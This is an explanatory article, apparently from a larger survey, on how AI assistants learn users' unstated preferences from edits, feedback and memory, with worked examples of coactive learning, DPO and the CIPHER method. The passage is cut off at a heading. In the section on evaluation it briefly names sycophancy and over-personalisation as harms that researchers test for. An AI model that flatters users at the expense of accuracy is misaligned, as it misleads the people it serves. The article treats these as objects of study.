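# How AI assistants learn individual users' unstated expectations from edits, feedback and memory

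## What it means to learn a user's unstated expectations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People use them to draft emails, summarise documents and answer questions. They seldom spell out everything they want, and often fix the result afterwards. For example, a user asks for a summary of an encyclopaedia article, gets a paragraph, and rewrites it as bullet points before pasting it into her notes. When she asks for another summary the next week, should the assistant start with bullet points?

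Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use a case much like this one. They conjecture that a hidden preference drives such edits and that plain language can describe it. A latent preference here is something a user wants from an output but has not stated, so the system has to infer it. The user may not have thought to mention it, or may not know she has it until she sees a draft that doesn't meet it. A user model is whatever a system keeps about one person to predict what that person wants. Any part of it written in ordinary language, such as "short emails, no formal closing", is a preference description.

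### What one edit can mean

The bullet points have several possible explanations, and each calls for different behaviour next week. She may like bullet points in general. She may have needed them only for that page of notes, which was already a list. She may want them for encyclopaedia articles but hate them in emails. If she also corrected a wrong date while rewriting, the assistant would be wrong to record that change as a personal preference, since every reader wants the right date.

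Some of a user's needs apply only once. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) describes a customer who asks a clerk the price of a ticket to New York and then asks when the next plane leaves. The clerk infers that the customer wants to travel, so he skips the next plane, which is full, and offers a seat on the 8:04. The same customer may come back tomorrow to meet someone arriving from New York, and a clerk who assumed yesterday's goal would then give the wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, Rich suggests that the effort spent on inferring a fact should be roughly proportional to how long the fact will stay useful.

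Preferences that hold only in some contexts are harder to learn because they last. Gao and colleagues give the example of a person who writes informally to family and formally to colleagues. An assistant that averages the two will write half-formal emails to everyone. Preferences also change over time, as when a novice who wanted every term explained becomes an expert who finds the explanations tiresome. This preference drift makes earlier evidence misleading even if the system interpreted it correctly at the time.

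Nothing in a single edit separates these explanations. Repetition helps, especially across different kinds of document, and so does asking.

### The learning loop

A system that learns from a user's reactions goes through the following steps.

1. The user supplies a context: the request, plus whatever else the assistant can see, such as the document on the screen or a calendar.
2. The assistant generates a response.
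3. The user reacts. She edits the text, complains, asks again, or copies it and leaves.
4. The system infers something from the reaction, for instance "prefers bullet points when taking notes".
5. The system stores the inference, ideally with a record of the context it came from.
6. In a later session, meaning another conversation or sitting, the system looks up what it stored and uses it for the next response.

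Memory is information that a system keeps from earlier sessions and makes available to the model in later ones. Without memory, an assistant can adapt within a conversation, but the user has to start over in the next one.

Gao and colleagues define the loop mathematically. In round t, the assistant receives a context xₜ and produces a response yₜ, which the user edits into yₜ′. The edit cost is cₜ = Δ(yₜ, yₜ′), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that converts one text into the other. Cutting "the meeting is on Tuesday" to "meeting Tuesday" takes three deletions if each word is one token. The aim is to minimize the total c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T over all T rounds. There is no separate test phase, because the assistant is evaluated and learns in every round.

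Edit cost is easy to count, but it measures how much work the user did, not how much the change mattered. Changing a few dashes and line breaks can satisfy a strong preference, while replacing fifty words may only update some facts. Feedback also depends on the system's earlier responses, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. Once the assistant always writes bullet points, a user who would now prefer a paragraph, but not enough to retype it, leaves no evidence of that preference.

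### What the signals cost and how far they can be trusted

Much of this evidence is implicit feedback, behaviour that hints at satisfaction although nobody gave it as a rating.

| Signal | Cost to the user | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Edit of a draft | The work of rewriting, which she often does anyway | Which changes reflect taste, which fix errors, which suit only this document |
| Stated correction ("no bullet points, please") | A sentence, plus noticing and naming the fault | Whether it covers this draft, this kind of document or everything |
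| Follow-up message, such as a rephrased request | Another turn of conversation | Whether the answer was bad, the request unclear or the goal new |
| Acceptance or silence | Nothing | Satisfaction, indifference, haste and giving up look alike |
| Stored history | No extra work, but more of her life on file | Which remarks concern her, and which still hold |

Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, argued against relying on direct questions to resolve the ambiguity, citing psychological experiments in which people reported poorly on their own thinking. She later added that people do not want to answer a string of questions before they can start work. These objections apply most strongly to questionnaires. A user's complaint about the draft in front of her is much more reliable than a description of her own character. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing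 style task* (2026) raises a concern about writing samples too, warning that making people write summaries from scratch just to help the system infer their style would probably worsen their experience.

Rich also saw the value of follow-up messages. She reasoned that a user who gets what he wanted will leave or move on to the next request, while one who didn't will try to restructure the question. But users who give up also leave, so leaving doesn't always mean that the user was satisfied.

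The standard account of how to interpret a user's silence comes from a television recommender that used only viewing records, described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008). Such records are ambiguous, because a viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a television may be on while its owner is asleep. The paper therefore separates preference from confidence. If r is the number of times a person watched a show, the system treats the show as liked when r is above zero and as not liked otherwise, and gives that label a weight of 1 + αr. Repeated viewing thus makes the system more confident that she likes the show, but doesn't change its estimate of how much she likes it. With α = 40, which worked well in the paper's tests, one full viewing gets a weight of 41 and two get 81, while a show she never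 watched counts as "not liked" with a weight of only 1.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant whose user has deleted the formal closing from nine emails. Edits have one advantage over viewing records, though, because they show both the text the user rejected and what replaced it. Hu and colleagues lacked this kind of negative evidence.

Stored history, by contrast, is plentiful but indirect. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *PERSONAMEM-V2* that most users treat chatbots as tools and reveal preferences only in passing, as when an email that someone wants polished mentions what she eats. But users also test assistants with invented scenarios and paste in messages that other people wrote, and a system can easily mistake either for facts about the user.

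### Where a system keeps its user model

*Aplaud* (2026) sorts personalisation methods into three types. Prompt-based methods store information about a user as text, encoding-based methods store it as a list of numbers, and parameter-based methods store it in the language model itself.

Text is the easiest to follow. A description of the user's preferences can go straight into the prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, which contains the user's request and any instructions and notes the system adds. The prompt must fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, so systems condense long histories or pick out relevant parts. They usually pick these parts through retrieval by similarity. The system converts each stored context into a list of numbers that reflects its content, does the same for the new request, and fetches the notes whose numbers are closest.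 A request for a new encyclopaedia article should then retrieve the note about bullet points. However, contexts with similar content can have different purposes. An email to a sister and an email to a manager about the same project may get similar numbers.

A user can read such a model, correct it and delete lines, though deleting a line achieves little if the system has already copied its content into another summary. The language model must also process the added text with every request. Jiang and colleagues reduce this processing by replacing conversation histories of 32,000 tokens with a readable memory of 2,000, but condensing loses detail. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that prompts steer surface behaviour more easily than underlying patterns of reasoning.

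A learned vector is a list of numbers that training adjusts until they predict what the user does. Hu and colleagues typically used between 20 and 200 numbers per viewer, which makes the vector small and quick to use. But no single number means "dislikes formal closings", and a user who opened the file could not correct it. Hu and colleagues did find a way to trace recommendations back to past viewing, using the particular algebra of their method. An operator can delete the whole vector, although removing the influence of a single episode means computing the vector again without that episode.

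The remaining option is to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training an existing model further is called fine-tuning, and the subtitle of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), "A Medley of Preference, Supervision, and Reward", lists three ways to use edits for it. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a request and the user's edited version as the target answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the model. The edited text can serve as the better response and the original draft as the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses with higher rewards. A response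 that needed little editing could receive a high reward.

Retraining a full model for each user would take a great deal of computing, so most work of this kind trains a small add-on per person, called an adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) treats the computing needed to train an adapter for every user as a bottleneck, and proposes a second network that generates the adapter from a user's profile in a single pass. Gao and colleagues worry that fine-tuning a model after its pre-release safety tests can void the assurance those tests gave. Nobody can read a user's preferences directly from an adapter. The operator can delete the file, but removing one unwanted lesson generally means training again without it. If a company has trained its shared model on many users' edits, there is no personal file to delete.

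### Why pooled preferences do not settle what one person wants

Assistants learn from human preferences before any individual user uses them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a technique that all the leading laboratories use. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response raters will prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that the model scores highly.

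Researchers usually assume that a rater chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. If a response x is worth u(x) to her, she prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and β sets how reliably she picks the response she values more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that RLHF fits one such model to everybody's comparisons, as though they all came from a single "mythical user".

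In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The fitted reward slightly favours directness, and training pushes the assistant towards directness for everyone. If each rater made only one comparison, the pooled data would look the same whether 60% of raters always preferred directness and the rest always preferred caveats, or every rater chose directness 60% of the time. Adding more raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not show which style the next user prefers.

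Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a minimal example. Two types of user are equally common, and there are two responses, one worth 1 to the first type and 0 to the second, and the other the reverse. Any policy that treats both types the same, including a coin toss, averages 1/2, while a policy that chooses by type averages 1. Pooling can also neglect people whose needs are rare but intense. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), ordinary preference learning gives too little weight to the low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of American student aid.

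An assistant doesn't necessarily need to build a model of each user from scratch. Bi and colleagues write a person's parameters as θ = θ₀ + δ, where θ₀ is shared by everyone and δ is how that person differs. In the classical methods they review, the estimate of δ stays close to zero until the person's own data justify moving it. This seems the right starting point for the woman with the bullet points. After one edit, the assistant should still rely mostly on what people in general want from a summary, but after ten consistent edits it should rely on her edits instead.

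### From Grundy to assistants with memory

A *Preface* to a journal issue of the late 1980s gives two starting dates for the study of user models: 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on how a dialogue program could work out a speaker's intentions, and 1979, when Rich reported on Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian would. Grundy asked new users to describe themselves in a few words, matched the words to stereotypes, and filled in the rest by assumption. From the first name John, it inferred that the user was a man, and therefore that he tolerated violence, liked fast plots and had no interest in romance. Rich knew these were guesses, so Grundy stored every belief with a confidence rating and the reasons for it, which allowed better evidence to overturn it. A bare line of text in a modern assistant's memory includes neither the rating nor the reasons.

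Recommender systems then stopped using explicit descriptions of each user. The developers of Tapestry, a system of the early 1990s, coined the term "collaborative filtering" for predicting one person's choices from the recorded behaviour of many, and the later television recommender represented each viewer as a vector. *PREF* (2025) traces a similar history in language technology. Early neural chatbots attached a vector to each speaker, later methods added small trainable modules for each user, and several recent projects have returned to plain-language profiles that users can edit. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now offer memory that persists across sessions.

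### How researchers test it

Theoretical work proves what a learner could recover from edits under stated assumptions, so its conclusions hold only where those assumptions do. Other studies use simulated users, which are language models given a hidden preference and told to react as a person with that preference would. Researchers can then check each inference against the right answer, but they wrote that answer themselves. Constructed benchmarks have the same strength and weakness, though they usually use long invented histories instead of live reactions. Logs of real conversations show what people did, but nobody is available to confirm what they wanted. Controlled comparisons, which run the same model with and without information about the user, are the best way to detect harms such as over-personalisation and sycophancy. Over-personalisation is using what the system knows about someone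 where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or damaging to the answer. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Audits of deployed products examine what real assistants store and do, usually without access to their internal workings.

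## What theory says edits can and cannot reveal

### How quickly repeated edits settle the matter

A user shortens an email draft. Suppose that someone with a lasting preference for brevity would do this with probability 0.8, and someone without one with probability 0.3, since some occasions call for a shorter text. Each such edit then multiplies the odds that the user has the lasting preference by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the user was equally likely to have or lack the preference at the start, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one edit, 0.88 after two, and 0.95 after three.

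If all three emails went to her manager, a third explanation is that she likes short emails to her manager but has no such taste elsewhere. This also predicts each edit with probability 0.8. If the three explanations start out equally likely, three edits leave the general taste and the manager-only taste at 0.49 each, and the one-off need at 0.03. A hundred more emails to the manager would leave the two tastes level, but a single report can separate them. If she shortens the report too, which a manager-only taste predicts with probability 0.3, the probability of the general taste rises to 0.72. If she leaves the report alone, it falls to 0.21.

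The calculation also covers only the explanations someone listed. She may have been cutting a disclaimer that the assistant put in every draft, and not have cared about length. If nobody listed that possibility, the calculation still assigns 0.95 to brevity. It also assumes that her taste is fixed, so it would be unreliable if her preferences changed over time.

### When the user leaves a draft alone

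An accepted draft is also evidence. With the same numbers, a user who prefers brevity accepts a long draft with probability 0.2, and a user who doesn't accepts it with probability 0.7. One acceptance therefore lowers the probability that the user prefers brevity from 0.5 to 0.22, and three lower it to 0.02.

Suppose she is too tired to edit half the time and sends whatever she gets. She then accepts a draft with probability 0.6 if she has the taste and 0.85 if she doesn't. If her tiredness is independent from draft to draft, three acceptances should lower the estimate from 0.5 to only 0.26. If it lasts through all three drafts or none of them, the estimate should fall only to 0.43. An assistant that ignores fatigue ends up almost certain that she likes long emails, even though her acceptances are almost no evidence of that.

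Edits, by contrast, stay just as informative when the user is tired. They become rarer, but this kind of fatigue halves both 0.8 and 0.3, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

### Learning from a version that is only better

Even a user who edits may stop early. She might cut two of an email's five paragraphs and send it, although she would have liked it shorter still. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) model such cases in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round, the system receives a context x and presents an output y, and the user returns a version ȳ that she values more than y. This version doesn't have to be y*, the output she would value most. The system learns only that she preferred ȳ to y, and never observes U(x, y), the value she places on an output y in context x.

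To prove anything, they need to assume that her corrections achieve a reasonable share of the possible improvement:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α(U(x, y*) − U(x, y)) − ξ

Here α, between 0 and 1, is that share, and ξ is the amount by which she falls short of it in a given round. If a draft is worth 4 to her and the best possible email is worth 10, α = 0.25 requires a correction worth at least 5.5. If she hurries and her correction is worth only 5, ξ is 0.5 for that round.

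Their basic learner represents each output as a list of features, such as its length and whether it has a formal closing, and keeps a weight for each one. It presents the output with the highest weighted total. When the user edits that output, the learner adds the features of her version to the weights and subtracts the features of the original. Deleting a formal closing therefore lowers the weight on formal closings. If she changes nothing, the two versions have the same features, so the weights stay the same and the learner learns nothing from her leaving the output alone.

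The regret in a round is U(x, y*) − U(x, y), the value she loses by getting y instead of the best output. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds satisfies

REG_T ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where R limits the size of the feature lists and ‖w*‖ is the size of the user's true weights. Four times as many rounds halve the second term. A user who closes only a quarter of the gap each time makes the bound four times looser than one who closes all of it, but that term still goes to zero. The first term does not go to zero if she keeps falling short by the same amount.

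The proof uses two facts about the learner's weights. First, the learner always presents the output that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's correction can't score higher under those weights. This keeps the size of the weights from growing faster than about √T. Second, each correction moves the weights in the direction of the user's true weights by exactly the value she gained from making it. The total value of her corrections therefore can't grow faster than about √T either, so the average value of a correction must shrink. Because each correction achieves at least a share α of the possible improvement, the average improvement still possible must shrink too.

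This guarantee concerns the outputs in the contexts that come up. It doesn't establish that the learned weights resemble the user's own. A learner that has only written to her manager can have very low regret and still be wrong about reports. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no learner can beat the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof uses an extreme version of the manager problem in which each round's context is unrelated to all earlier ones, so even perfect corrections teach the learner nothing about the next round.

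The theorem also depends on having the right features. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) notes that the model assumes the user and the learner both have the complete list of features at all times. If the user cuts sentences because they sound apologetic, and tone isn't on the list, the learner may attribute the change to length.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour gives usable corrections by reanalysing a study in which 16 undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Five human assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, and Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest that a learner could discard those. The pattern held for students who, without knowing it, received the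 results in reverse order or with the top two swapped. These results are encouraging, but the assessors judged relevance to the question, which most people would agree on, so the study doesn't show that clicks reveal a personal taste.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to edits of language model output in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They too require only that the edits improve the text, and they note that such feedback is often available for each user separately.

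### Three kinds of evidence in one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano, Chi and Gao) compares what different training methods can learn from the same log of edits. Each entry contains a context x, a draft y from the original model, and the user's version y′. The log can come from one person or many. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to text y in context x, and π_ref is the same probability under the original model.

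- **Imitation**, or supervised fine-tuning on y′, maximises the average of log π(y′ | x).
- **Preference learning** applies DPO, with y′ as the better text, and maximises the average of log σ(β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]).
- **Cost learning** uses only how much the user changed. It fits a function f(x, y) to the recorded edit costs by least squares, then trains the model to minimise the predicted cost plus a penalty, β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], for departing from the original model. Because f may be badly wrong about texts unlike those in the log, the theoretical version substitutes the highest cost that any function consistent with the log would predict.

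The methods differ in how they treat drafts that users accept without editing. The paper records such a draft as an "empty edit", with y′ = y and a cost of zero. Imitation trains the model to repeat the draft. Under DPO, the two terms cancel, so the draft has no effect. Cost learning counts it as the best possible result. If many users accept drafts because they are tired, those acceptances therefore distort DPO's training the least.

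### What the theorems assume about the editor

The theorems need a definition of the ideal policy, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Misra and colleagues define it through the expected edit cost c(x, y):

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

The ideal assistant writes as the original model does, except that it is more likely to produce texts the user would change little. A smaller β strengthens this tendency.

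They then assume that the user's edits lean towards this ideal. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that she turns y into y′, the "balance equation" requires

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose the ideal policy is three times as likely to produce a certain short email as a certain long one. The user must then be three times as likely to edit the long email into the short one as to do the reverse. Her edits therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which y′ is preferred to y with probability σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β), which justifies running DPO on them. In ordinary preference data the model writes both responses, but here the user wrote one of them.

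The assumption allows for noise, but it treats the user's edits as direct evidence of what she prefers. Deleting a paragraph is much easier than writing one, so someone who deletes readily and seldom adds will appear to prefer short texts. In the paper's very simple example of a user who satisfies the equation, one response is right, all the others are equally wrong, and every change takes the same effort.

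A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of turning it into the ideal response in one go. The two assumptions together give the contraction lemma. Write q∘π for the texts that result when she edits the drafts of a policy π. Then

‖q∘π − π*‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖π − π*‖

where the double bars measure total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. If the model starts at a distance of 0.6 from the ideal and γ is 0.5, her edited texts are at most 0.3 away. With γ = 0.1, they may still be 0.54 away. The reason is that every draft has at least a chance γ of ending up as the same ideal response, so at least that share of the difference disappears.

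This suggests training on the edited texts, letting her edit the new drafts, and repeating. Five perfect rounds would reduce 0.6 to about 0.02 with γ = 0.5, but only to about 0.35 with γ = 0.1. Misra and colleagues prove that such a procedure, run in longer and longer batches, has a total regret that grows roughly as √T.

### When each method needs the least data

The main theorems cover the usual case, in which a developer has one log of edits and trains on it once. They all assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy.

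Imitation needs on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/ε² edits, where |Π| is the number of policies the training can choose from, ε is the error the developer will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. It also has an error of about (1 − γ) times the distance between the original model and the ideal, which more data cannot remove. This error remains because the model learns to write what users turn drafts into, even if users stop editing halfway to the ideal. Imitation is the best choice when this remaining error is below ε, either because users edit drafts all the way to the ideal or because the original model was nearly right.

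DPO has no such leftover error, and its bound doesn't contain γ, since it needs only the direction of each edit. Its data requirement grows with a coverage coefficient, C_PREF, which compares a policy's errors on texts it writes itself with its errors on texts like those in the log. If the trained model will write much as the original did, the coefficient is small, and DPO can need far fewer edits than the alternatives. The requirement can become very large if training leads the model to write kinds of text that the log hardly covers.

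Cost learning doesn't rely on the balance equation, but it is limited by two other quantities. The first is the complexity of the possible cost functions, measured by their "eluder dimension", which is roughly the length of the longest series of examples in which each one can still be surprising after the earlier ones. The second is how rarely the original model produces what the ideal model would. If the ideal model always gave one response that the original gives 1% of the time, this factor would be 100. Cost learning is the better method when users stop halfway and the log covers preferences poorly, provided that the original model sometimes produces good responses and the edit cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

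However, a developer can't look up γ or C_PREF before choosing a method, so the theorems are more useful for understanding why a method might fail than for deciding which one to use.

### The test with strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested whether these trade-offs show up in practice using the summarising and email tasks of Gao and colleagues, in which the simulated user's hidden preference depends on the type of source article. One such preference is "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the larger Qwen 3 32B simulated the user.

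They built two versions of this user. The strong editor corrects a draft on every point of the hidden preference, while the weak editor corrects only a few points, chosen at random. The same ideal text would satisfy both, but the weak editor reaches it more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller γ. They trained each model on logs of 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from one kind of editor, then tested it on 200 new requests, always with the strong editor. The table gives the average edit cost per request as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method across the four settings.

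| Method | Summaries, strong editor's log | Summaries, weak editor's log | Emails, strong editor's log | Emails, weak editor's log | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.736 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.870 |
| Imitation and DPO in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Bandit choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

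Imitation behaves as the contraction lemma predicts. On summaries, it nearly halves the edit cost when it learns from strong editors but barely reduces it when it learns from weak ones. On emails, strong editors also help more, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

The DPO results are harder to explain, because a simple reading of the theory suggests that DPO copes with any editor and that thorough edits can only help it. After training on the strong editor's summaries, DPO did worse than the untrained model (1.08 against 0.95, where lower is better), while training on the weak editor's half-finished edits improved the score to 0.83. The same reversal appeared when Llama 3.3 70B took over as the editor for the test (0.97 against 0.85), so it was not specific to the original simulated user.

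One likely reason is that DPO depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. A model can satisfy it by making the original draft very unlikely without making the edited version likely, and the probability then goes to other, unwanted texts. The DPO models did tend to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers had to trim the outputs of every method to compensate. Thorough rewrites may also be so unlike the model's own drafts that the coverage coefficient is large. The combined objective's result fits the first explanation, since that objective adds a direct reward for making the edited text likely, and its cost on the same log was 0.21. But the experiment didn't measure coverage or check whether the simulated editors obey the balance equation, so it can't confirm which of these caused the problem.

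The last method in the table doesn't require choosing a model in advance. It keeps the models trained with imitation, DPO and the combined objective, and treats the choice between them as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice between slot machines. It tries each model once, then picks the one with the lowest average edit cost so far minus a bonus of α√(log t / N), where t is the request number, N is how often it has used that model, and α here sets how much it explores. The bonus favours models it has tried little, in case an early bad result was unlucky.

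This ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap, 0.159, but the combined objective came within 0.003 of it, and results varied by much more than that across the three runs. On emails with the strong editor's log, the ensemble did slightly worse on average than each of the models it was choosing from. The paper warns that exploring can hurt performance when one model is always best. The results do support the claim that using two kinds of evidence from an edit is safer than relying on one.

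Cost learning doesn't appear in the table because the authors analysed it but never ran it. They had difficulty implementing it, so its theorem remains untested.

As with the manager's emails, the right preference depends on context, so the assistant has to work out from the article which one applies. In one failure in the paper, the hidden preference was for an inquisitive tone, foreshadowing and emojis, but the model produced a plain list of questions and answers. In another, the preference was for questions and answers, but the model wrote an ordinary paragraph.

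### Behaviour and considered preference

Everything so far assumes that what people do with a draft reflects what they want. This is true by definition for Misra and colleagues, because they define the ideal policy as the one that favours texts with low edit costs. If a user regularly deletes caveats from reports because they are tedious, but later regrets it, a perfect learner will still stop writing caveats, and more edits won't reveal the mistake.

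*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) makes the general objection. It compares an online platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the wishes of the second as what the person really wants. She consumes a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, with probability p, the impulsive self carries on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. It gets an average value v̄ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it has a probability q of still wanting more. The time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere. If she uses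 the platform at all, the expected length of her session and its value to her are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v̄ = 2 and W = 1. With q = 0.8 and no impulsive behaviour, she looks at 5 items and the session is worth 5 to her. Better content could lengthen the session to 10 items by raising q to 0.9, and its value would rise to 10. More compulsive content could produce the same length by raising p to 5/6, but the value would fall to 0. The platform sees 10 items in both cases. If it pushes p any higher, she stops coming, so recorded engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

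The platform in the model makes this mistake even though its only goal is to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in working purely for the user would make the same mistake if it could see only her activity. A personal assistant working purely for her would too, under the same condition.

The objection arguably applies less to edits than to viewing time. Rewriting a paragraph takes effort and some thought, and nobody does it as automatically as they scroll to the next video, so edits are better evidence of considered preference. The objection applies much more to accepted drafts, because accepting is easy, and a user may accept a pleasant but poor draft for that reason alone.

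Kleinberg and colleagues also argue against giving up on behaviour. Some content doesn't appeal to impulse, and a platform can safely offer more of it. When better content is the only thing that changes, longer sessions do mean happier users. Even an appeal to impulse can be good for people if it comes with more value. Suppose that in the example above v̄ rises by 0.8p as p increases. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9, so behaviour is a good guide over only part of the range.

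Whether she comes back gives a little more information, because in their model the forward-looking self decides whether to visit. But in their examples of compulsive content, the settings that maximise engagement leave her indifferent between visiting and staying away, so continued use shows only that she is no worse off with the product than without it.

Their more useful proposal is to combine behaviour with a small amount of other data about what people value, and to interpret both together using a model of the inner conflict. A writing assistant could occasionally ask a user, a few days later, whether she is still glad that the report went out without its caveats.

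## Simulated-user experiments on inferring preferences from edits

Gao and colleagues tested which preferences a language model recovers from edits in practice, whereas the theorems describe what a learner could recover from a well-behaved editor. In their test, PRELUDE, the assistant must infer a description of the user's preferences before each response. They also built an algorithm for this task, called CIPHER. The model's weights never change, so everything the system learns about the user is text that goes into the prompt.

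### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a store of past contexts, each paired with a preference description. In every round it goes through these steps.

1. It retrieves the k stored contexts most similar to the new one, such as a document to summarise. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. If it has retrieved several descriptions, it asks the language model to merge them into one short phrase that keeps the most common preferences.
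3. It adds that phrase to the prompt, and the model writes a response.
4. The user edits the response or leaves it alone, and CIPHER counts the edit cost.
5. If the cost is above a small threshold, CIPHER gives the model both versions and asks what they reveal about the user's taste in style and formatting. Otherwise it skips the question and keeps the phrase from step 2.
6. It stores the resulting description under the new context.

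One of the documents in the experiments is an encyclopaedia article about Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic. Suppose it comes first. The store is empty, so the model summarises the article in ordinary paragraphs. The user replaces them with a list of labelled points, such as the location, capital and founding date. The edit cost is high, so CIPHER prompts the model to explain the change, and the model might output "concise, bullet points".

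Suppose the next document is an article about a neighbouring province. CIPHER retrieves the note, the model writes the draft in bullet points, and the user changes nothing. CIPHER then stores "concise, bullet points" with the second article as well. If it instead prompted the model to explain the difference between the two identical texts, the model would output that the user has no preference, and storing that output would undo what CIPHER had learned.

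If the second document were a film review, CIPHER would still retrieve the note about bullet points, because it always takes the closest contexts, however distant they are. The user would have to fix the review, and the store would contain better matches only after more rounds.

The rule for small edits is sensible, but it treats an accepted draft as proof that the whole description was right, which may explain an error that persisted in the experiments. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, with simple English and emojis. The description learned in round 20 included emojis but also bullet points, which the user hadn't asked for, and they were still there in round 193. Such errors would spread faster with a tired user who accepts every draft.

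### The simulated user and the edit costs

GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The assistant summarised five kinds of document and turned four kinds of notes into emails, and the user had a different hidden preference for each kind. For example, news articles had to become playful stories for young children, film reviews had to become questions and answers, and emails about personal problems had to be short and informal with no closing. Each experiment ran for 200 rounds with the kinds of document mixed, and the assistant was never told which kind it was working on.

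GPT-4 played the user. It first answered yes or no to whether the draft suited someone with the hidden preference, and rewrote the draft only if the answer was no. Gao and colleagues added this question because GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it directly for a revision, even if the draft already fit.

The table gives the total number of tokens edited over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. For methods with several versions, it shows the best version for each task.

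| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |
| Never learns | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Infers one description from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Infers one description from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Sees similar past edits as raw examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Sees similar past edits and names the preference before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
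| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |

The user edits about 241 tokens per summary when the assistant never learns, 165 when it uses CIPHER, and 33 when it is given the user's preference. For emails, the figures are 156, 42 and 9. CIPHER therefore achieves a little over a third of the reduction in editing that comes from being given the preference on summaries, and more than three quarters on emails.

Learning one preference for all contexts did worse on summaries than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a description pushes the model towards one style, which makes the draft harder to correct when the style is wrong. For example, a film review written as a fairy tale needs more editing than a neutral one. The figure of 65,218 varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance, but the figure of 57,915 was consistent. For a product that keeps a single profile per user, the failure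 of a single learned preference is probably the most important result in the table.

### Lower costs without the right preference

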